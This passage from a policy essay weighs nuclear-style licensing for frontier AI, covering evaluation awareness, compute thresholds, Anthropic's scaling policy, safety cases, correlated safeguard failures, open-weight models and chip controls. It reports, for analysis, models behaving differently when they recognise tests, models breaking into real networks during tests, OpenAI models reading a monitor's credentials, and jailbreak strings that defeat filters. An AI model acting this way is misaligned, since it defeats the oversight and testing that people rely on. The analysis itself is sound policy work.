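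Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more in scenarios built to tempt it when Anthropic altered its internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such remarks had little effect. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

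A regulator who relied on good behaviour in tests would be taking a risk, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Methods that alter a model's internal activity may reduce this risk. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A regulator would need access to the model's parameters to repeat this, and the licence would have to require that access.

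Models also mistake real situations for tests. The Anthropic models that broke into real companies in 2026 at first thought their targets were part of an exercise. A model that has learned that nothing in a test matters may be dangerous when it makes this mistake.

### Counting computation instead

A compute threshold avoids these problems, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. For an ordinary language model the total is about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

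6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", a rule that Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion:

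6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the Llama model's training computation, which put it below the European threshold, but it beat the Llama model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

The gap widens with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴. A count of training operations also leaves out the computation that models such as OpenAI's o1 use after training.

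Some quantities are good measures of danger. The Select Agent Program exempts researchers who hold no more than 1,000 milligrams of the poison ricin, which makes sense because more ricin can kill more people. Training computation measures the size of the developer's effort and is a much weaker guide to what the model can do. Regulators can use it to decide which developers must test their models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether those models pass.

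### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic tried to set a graded standard for itself in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels. It was the first framework of this kind from an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

| Level | Models it was for | What it required |
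|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing special |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities but little practical help beyond what a search engine offers | Training to refuse harmful requests, rules for users, and basic security |
| ASL-3 | Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, continual red-teaming, and security against most thieves |
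| ASL-4 and above | Models more dangerous still | Left for later |

A biosafety officer can choose a containment level from what doctors already know about an organism, but Anthropic had to test each new model to learn the relevant facts, and the results soon became unclear.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with Opus 4, against 25 percent with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter precautions provisionally. These included filters trained to block help with such weapons, a rule that two people must approve access to the model's parameters, and a limit on how fast data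 could leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow the theft of the very large file that contains the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research now took judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR, an outside reviewer, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A regulator can hardly base licences on a threshold if well-informed reviewers cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

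Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of early December, keeps the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, it drops the lists of required controls as "overly rigid" and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

Anthropic also changed what it promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped, careless competitors would set the pace. A law binding every developer would remove much of that problem but would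 not make the thresholds easier to measure.

### Safety cases for AI

A "strong argument" of this sort is a safety case. An invented one for a chatbot might run as follows:

- *Claim.* Releasing the model to the public will not make an untrained person significantly more likely to produce a known virus.
- *Argument.* The model knows enough to help, but filters block nearly all such help, and staff will suspend anyone who gets past the filters before the person has learned enough to succeed.
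- *Evidence.* Experts needed 40 hours on average to get past the filters, and in trials staff suspended nine out of ten intruders within a day.

A good regulator would ask how much an intruder could learn in that day, whether the experts were as skilled as a hostile government's, and whether the filters cover every way of reaching the model. The last question turned out to matter when Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company had not noticed, and it revised its February assessment. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case contained the same kind of error, because it started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

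Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real example, a section arguing that a model with harmful aims is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models have little ability to act covertly and that Anthropic would probably have noticed widespread harmful tendencies. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce a badly behaved model. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the claims at once.

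Outside review has been improving but still depends on the company's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. It has since given METR access like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A government regulator could use such evidence while keeping it confidential, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does with reactor designs. Like METR, it would also find that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

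### Whether the safeguards fail independently

Most safety cases for AI rely on several barriers, so the result depends heavily on whether the barriers can fail together. Suppose a developer has three, and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs on 1 occasion in 1,000, and the other failures add almost nothing:

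0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001.

The barriers now fail together about 1,000 times as often. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would not help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for ASL-3: controls on who gets access, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered attacks. These layers share weaknesses because the filters and much of the monitoring are themselves AI models, so wording that confuses one may confuse another. In 2023 researchers found strings of odd text that defeated the safety training of small open-weight models, and many of them also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which other companies had built.

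The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show how one mistake can defeat different kinds of barriers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, to the three the company had already disclosed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the only remaining barriers were the sealed environment and the model's own restraint. A mistaken internet connection unsealed the environment. It also gave the model less reason to hold back, because the instructions still described a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the break-ins to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

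Later monitoring also did not reliably catch the failure. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A capable model that tried to evade its safeguards would be a shared cause of failure, meaning a single cause that can defeat several safeguards at once. Unlike a flood or any other shared cause in a reactor, it could look for a way past all of them. OpenAI's models read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them.

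When nuclear engineers doubt that safety barriers will fail independently, they make the barriers as different as possible. The British reactor Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, has one computer-based shutdown system and a second that uses magnetic components and no software. An AI developer could likewise combine AI filters with protections that do not rely on AI, such as running dangerous tests on computers physically disconnected from the internet. A regulator could require this without knowing exactly how often either barrier fails.

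### Setting a limit on the risk

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set limits on certain risks and that developers show their activities stay below them. Hatz calls this approach a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Developers would supply evidence about the model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. This variety matters because a model's internal activity or training records might reveal that it behaves well only in tests.

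Several groups have begun to produce the numbers needed to set such limits. In late 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each kind, it estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. To get these estimates, it asked experts, and AI models playing the part of experts, what a given test score would imply for each factor.

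In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. It fell to about 0.4 percent with safeguards on the models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

These studies use the logic of probabilistic risk assessment, but with expert opinion in place of failure records. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, as SaferAI's do, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of

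3^√4 = 9

in either direction. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year might then really be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. If the experts were too optimistic about every factor, the true figure would be 81 times higher, or about 1 in 120. An estimate this rough is of little use when a model is close to the limit, though it could still identify one whose estimated risk is thousands of times too high or comfortably low.

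Heidy Khlaaf, the former auditor of nuclear systems who criticised OpenAI's test environment, raises a more basic objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argues that engineers can judge a system's safety only for a defined use in defined conditions. A self-driving car, for instance, may be safe on dry motorways and unsafe in snow. A general-purpose model has no such boundaries, so nobody can list its hazards, and a safety claim about it has no clear meaning. Khlaaf still favours strict rules, and argued in *Time* the same year that companies that compare AI with nuclear technology should accept nuclear standards of proof.

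Khlaaf's argument is right about safety in general, as the Therac-25 showed. No test could show that a model is safe for every hospital, bank and school that might use it. But a licence for frontier AI need not cover every use. A regulator could name a few catastrophic outcomes, such as help with a contagious virus or an escape from a test, and require a safety case against each.

The difficulty remains, because people can ask for help with a virus in endless ways. A reactor has defined operating limits, such as a coolant temperature above which the operator must shut it down, but a public chatbot accepts almost any text. The developer can set some limits by restricting who uses the model and which tools it can reach. The safety case then covers a particular model with its safeguards and users, which is much closer to what Khlaaf's method requires.

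### When nobody can show that a model is safe

Advocates of licensing can reply that the applicant is responsible for overcoming poor measurement, just as Oklo was responsible for filling the gaps in its application to the NRC. On this view, the government should refuse permission until a company can show that its model will not help start a pandemic.

The history of nuclear power partly supports this reply. American regulators had licensed reactors for about two decades before the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated how often reactors would have accidents. Until then, regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions, containment buildings and distance from cities. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it could not rule out a danger and added protections as if the danger were real.

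However, pessimism was easier to apply to reactors, because engineers knew how much radioactive material could escape. There is no agreed upper limit on what a frontier model could do. A regulator who demanded proof against every conceivable catastrophe would refuse every model, which amounts to a ban. People who want a ban should argue for it openly instead of imposing an impossible test. Vague standards also give officials great power over whom they approve, which was one reason the courts objected to the encryption rules in Daniel Bernstein's case. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

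A more workable rule would require stronger evidence of safety as more people gain access to a model. A developer might need only good containment to test the model in a sealed environment, more evidence to use it throughout the company, and a full safety case to offer it to the public. If the evidence for a stage fell short, the model would stay at the previous one. The regulator would have to publish in advance what evidence each stage requires, even if it could not state the risk as a number.

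Companies already hold models back in this way when they choose to. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. For now, Anthropic itself decides when its evidence is good enough to end the pause.

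## Whether control can hold when models can be copied

Anthropic's pause binds only Anthropic. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights (trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that, by one broad measure, the model is as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Premise 5 is that control over licensed developers remains effective even though models can be copied and developers elsewhere can build their own.

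### What makes a thing controllable

*Excludability* is the degree to which an owner or a government can keep others from a thing. A concert in a hall is highly excludable because the organisers can turn people away at the door, but a firework display is not, because anyone nearby can watch. Nuclear licensing depends on excludability. A company that built a reactor without a licence could not run it, because nobody could lawfully sell it fuel, but anyone with a computer and a copy of an AI model can use the model.

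| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Pathogen samples | Trained model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High | Varies: anthrax occurs in soil, but only two laboratories officially hold smallpox | None after publication | High, since demand exceeds supply |
| Detectability | Fairly high: the plants are large and the material is radioactive | Low: a vial is tiny | Low | High for a data centre, low for one chip |
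| Ease of copying | Impossible | Easy for a trained person, since organisms multiply | Trivial and exact | Extremely hard |
| Cost to make | Billions of dollars for a plant | Often little | Up to billions at the frontier, almost nothing for a copy | Tens of thousands of dollars each |
| Number of makers | About a dozen countries | Thousands of laboratories | Tens of organisations near the frontier | One company makes most of them |

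Weights resemble pathogens more than they resemble uranium. Amazon's Ergo, the most capable American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each they fill 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would transfer them in

1.1 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 8,800 seconds,

or about two and a half hours.

For decades, laboratory regulators have dealt with hazards that copy themselves. The Select Agent Program controls them, imperfectly, by requiring registration and approval of transfers. It has two advantages that an AI regulator would lack: growing a dangerous organism safely takes skill, and nobody offers live samples on a public website.

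### Chips in the role of uranium

Because weights are so hard to control, some researchers propose controlling the hardware instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres that use conspicuous amounts of power. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and officials can count them and work out how much computation they can perform. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. When the paper was published, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could make.

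A licensing authority could use these facts to find the developers it needs to regulate. It might keep a register of chips and require cloud companies to report very large training runs. It could then check whether applicants had truthfully reported how much computation they used, and identify companies that had never applied for a license.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025) that chips could be easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build locks into them. A chip could stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new permission code. It could also help to prove where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds can be at most

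300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

away. Several stations sending such messages could narrow down its location.

Sastry and colleagues describe several limits to this approach. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given ability. Some specialised models, perhaps in biology, could be dangerous despite needing little computation. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, and monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and using chip controls only where the risk justifies acting in advance. Its 19 authors disagree about which of the measures they describe, if any, would be desirable.

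Control over chips also does not last as long as control over uranium. A reactor needs fuel for as long as it operates, but a finished model can run on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. Chip controls are therefore much better for finding out who is training a frontier model than who is running a copy of one.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, deny that chips can play this role. They describe the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers already bring chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms can partly replace chips.

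The evidence on chips is less one-sided than this. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is less than a tenth of the up-front cost of a single one-gigawatt AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at $38 billion. Huawei has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives its computing capacity as 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Access to chips therefore still looks fairly controllable. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that the shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind, so the controls protect a large lead in hardware better than a lead in model capabilities.

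*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) accepts that governments can influence who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips, but objects that the models are hard to control once built. Power reactors can run on fuel that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so the United States can help other countries with nuclear energy on condition that they do not enrich uranium themselves. AI has no equivalent of this fuel, since the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a nerve agent. Sending a model file across a border is also less conspicuous than moving a reactor. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a small amount of extra training, which is cheap.

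Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A chief executive can likewise decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, but any harm would come later, through users the company does not control. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies often mislead, yet concludes that the US government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats, a conclusion many supporters of licensing would welcome.

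Much of this criticism is aimed at *non-proliferation*, the attempt to keep a technology out of other countries' hands. Safety licensing has a more modest aim, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes American reactors safer even though it cannot stop another country from building an unsafe one. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they go on sale, as a better model for AI. Someone can therefore reject the comparison with non-proliferation and still favour prior approval. The criticism is much harder to answer if licensing is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently.

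### How far behind the open models are

If licensing can only delay the spread of an ability, its value depends partly on how long the delay lasts. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

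The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found somewhat longer gaps. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Faulty hosting may explain part of that difference, since people who run private tests often use outside companies to run the open models. The largest AI companies also have unreleased models, so their true lead is probably longer than any of these figures.

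*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking as of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for a newer model.

Matching a closed model once is easier than matching it reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed the kind of attack on a small simulated company network that Mythos Preview first completed in April, but in only one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control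 of the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

An ability therefore seems to reach open-weight models three to eight months after the public first gets it in a closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Once people can run a model with the ability on such a card, a register of data-centre chips would no longer help a regulator find who is using that ability.

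### What falling costs do to a threshold

The cost of getting a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate. Over two years that is a factor of

13 × 13 = 169.

Suppose a regulator decides today that a dangerous ability needs no controls because using it costs $100,000, more than most criminals can afford. In two years, using it would cost about $590.

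The price of a newly achieved level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an overall decline of fivefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 would fall to between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years, and the regulator's assumption would still be badly out of date.

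All these figures measure the price of *using* a model. Most proposed thresholds concern *training*, which gets cheaper more slowly. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it falls eightfold in two years. Chips also get cheaper, by about 30 percent a year for the same performance in a study that Keep the Future Human cites. The cost of training a model of fixed ability would then fall by a factor of about 16:

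$1 billion × 0.7² ÷ 8 ≈ $61 million.

| Quantity, for a fixed level of ability | Now | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of use, falling 13-fold a year | $100,000 | $590 |
| Training computation, halving every eight months | 10²⁶ operations | 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Training cost, with cheaper chips as well | $1 billion | $61 million |

If a law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer two years from now could use an eighth of that amount to match a model trained at the threshold today, and the law would not cover the new model. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the European Union's threshold in much this way, as did Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, but it scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

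Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but the law would then cover more and more developers. They could instead let it rise with costs at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A rising threshold would keep the number of licensed companies small, but the law would stop covering each dangerous ability as it became cheaper to develop. Lawmakers would in effect be choosing between the two definitions of frontier AI that Toner and Fist described. A regulator can keep track of the companies at the cutting edge, but covering every model above a fixed level of risk may eventually mean regulating thousands of developers and people with home computers.

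### Whether development would move abroad

Opponents of strict rules often say that a country that adopts them will only drive AI development elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues similarly worry that rules restricting access to information such as algorithms may burden law-abiding people at home while foreigners and criminals ignore them. Aguirre, who wants much stricter rules than most people, agrees that a company can generally escape a local ban by moving.

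AI companies could move abroad more easily than reactor operators can. A power station has to be connected to its customers' grid, but an AI company can serve Ohio from almost any country with good internet connections. Its existing data centres are not much of an obstacle either. If Anthropic's computing needs kept growing fourfold a year, about three-quarters of the capacity it used a year from now would be new, and it could put that capacity abroad.

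A government can make moving abroad less attractive in two ways. It can apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as Europe's Cyber Resilience Act does. This would cover a foreign company's products but not its internal tests, and a model that escaped from a test abroad could attack computers anywhere. A government that controls the supply of chips could also require safe testing from anyone who buys them in large numbers, much as the United States attaches conditions to nuclear cooperation. This would work only while buyers had no good alternative.

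Even if no company moved, foreign competitors might overtake the licensed ones. Suppose an American company finishes a model and the regulator takes six months to approve its release, while a foreign developer that needs no licence is four months behind. The public would then get a comparable foreign model two months before the American one. If the review took 18 months, as the NRC's does for a construction permit, the gap would be 14 months. Delay might slow the foreign developer too, because companies often train new models partly on the answers of better ones, but nobody knows by how much.

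This is a good reason to keep reviews shorter than the lead, but a much weaker reason to oppose containment rules for testing. Requiring a developer to disconnect its most dangerous tests from the internet doesn't make it wait for official approval before selling a product. The failure of encryption controls in the 1990s is also an imperfect warning, because rival encryption software took few resources to write.

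### What the time is for

Few companies can build at the frontier, so a regulator can find and license all those in its own country. Licensing would help prevent escapes by the newest models, because those happen inside these companies. It would do less to prevent misuse, because criminals can wait for an open-weight model with the same ability. Supporters of licensing reply that a delay is still valuable, and Horowitz and Kahn partly agree. They say export controls give a country a window of time, and that the policy question is how to use it.

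AISI describes the lag in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. Companies that maintain important software can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Software makers therefore have to get fixes onto users' computers much faster, as well as find more flaws.

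Biological defences take longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines took 11 months, which is longer than closed models' lead over open ones, so governments would have to begin preparing before a model with the dangerous ability exists. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and this check still works after someone has stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would help against any outbreak, whether or not AI played a part.

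Governments also need the time to reach agreements with one another. The most capable open-weight model is Chinese, so an American licence does not apply to its developer. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so together they could set rules that others would find hard to avoid. They suggest starting with something smaller than a shared licence, such as telling each other about dangerous AI incidents and the start of very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement during the Cold War, when they promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea.

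## What strict regulation would cost, and who would gain from it

Warning agreements between governments would cost AI developers almost nothing, but licences could cost them a lot. Premise 6 is that the safety gained from licensing is worth the cost. Critics usually cite American nuclear power, where they say regulators made a clean source of electricity so expensive that companies almost stopped building plants.

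### Why American reactors became so expensive

Most technologies get cheaper as companies gain experience in making them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite for 107 American nuclear plants. The cost of building a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four main standard designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

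Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only large American reactors both started and finished this century. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts their cost at about $35 billion. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that they opened seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate.

Regulation explains part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied new safety requirements to partly built plants. Pielke, a political scientist, considers such changes the best-documented cause of the rise. Plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the rules, because some utilities deliberately slowed construction when demand for electricity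 grew more slowly than expected.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the parts of the plant. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 percent of that increase to safety staff and procedures that interfered with construction. Management was often poor. Interviews suggested that workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in one another's way.

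Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared models of two American plants entering service in 1987, one well built and one typical. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. They divided the blame as follows:

| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
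| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| The regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share, 22.2 percent, looks small partly because both plants in the comparison had to satisfy the NRC, so it leaves out whatever the NRC's rules added to the cost of the well-built plant. The shares also depend on assumptions, such as how skilled the subcontractors were. Bad management is also hard to separate from regulation. In 1988 the Department of Energy's cost database, which both studies use, listed multiplying safety rules among the causes, along with the constant redesign they prompted, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

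*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) examined 349 reactors in seven countries and found that construction costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States. In South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the plants, costs fell continuously, according to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse the study of picking convenient data and object that it leaves out interest. This matters because interest is how a company pays for delay. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, the company spends the money evenly and it borrows at 10 percent. Each dollar is then on loan for about half the construction time:

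- Six years: $5 billion × 1.1³ ≈ $6.7 billion
- Twelve years: $5 billion × 1.1⁶ ≈ $8.9 billion

A study that ignores interest would report the same cost for both plants.

China is an exception. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, while in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. The article credits domestic suppliers, cheap state-backed loans and stable regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that there are few independent checks on Chinese costs.

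Safety rules therefore don't have to make a technology unaffordable, but changing them halfway through a project is very expensive. AI licensing could avoid much of this cost, because developers finish new models so often that a new rule could start with the next one. But stable rules alone don't keep costs down. The NRC issued Vogtle's licences in 2012, before most of the construction, yet workers there and at a similar project in South Carolina laid concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed.

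### Deaths from reactors and from coal

Strict licensing may have made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that plants that waited longer for an operating licence later reported fewer minor incidents. A review 10 percent longer was associated with about 4 percent fewer incidents. This is only a correlation, and it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

Nuclear power's overall record is very good. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. Its figures are 24.6 deaths for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary enormously, but the conclusion survives a high one. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament put the toll at up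 to 60,000. The world's reactors have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so Chernobyl alone would then account for

60,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour,

which is still less than a quarter of the figure for gas.

This means that failing to build a nuclear plant can also kill people. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant generates that electricity instead, the expected toll is

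7.9 × 24.6 ≈ 194 deaths a year.

With gas, the figure is about 22. The estimate for coal is based on older European plants, and coal plants with modern filters kill fewer people than it suggests.

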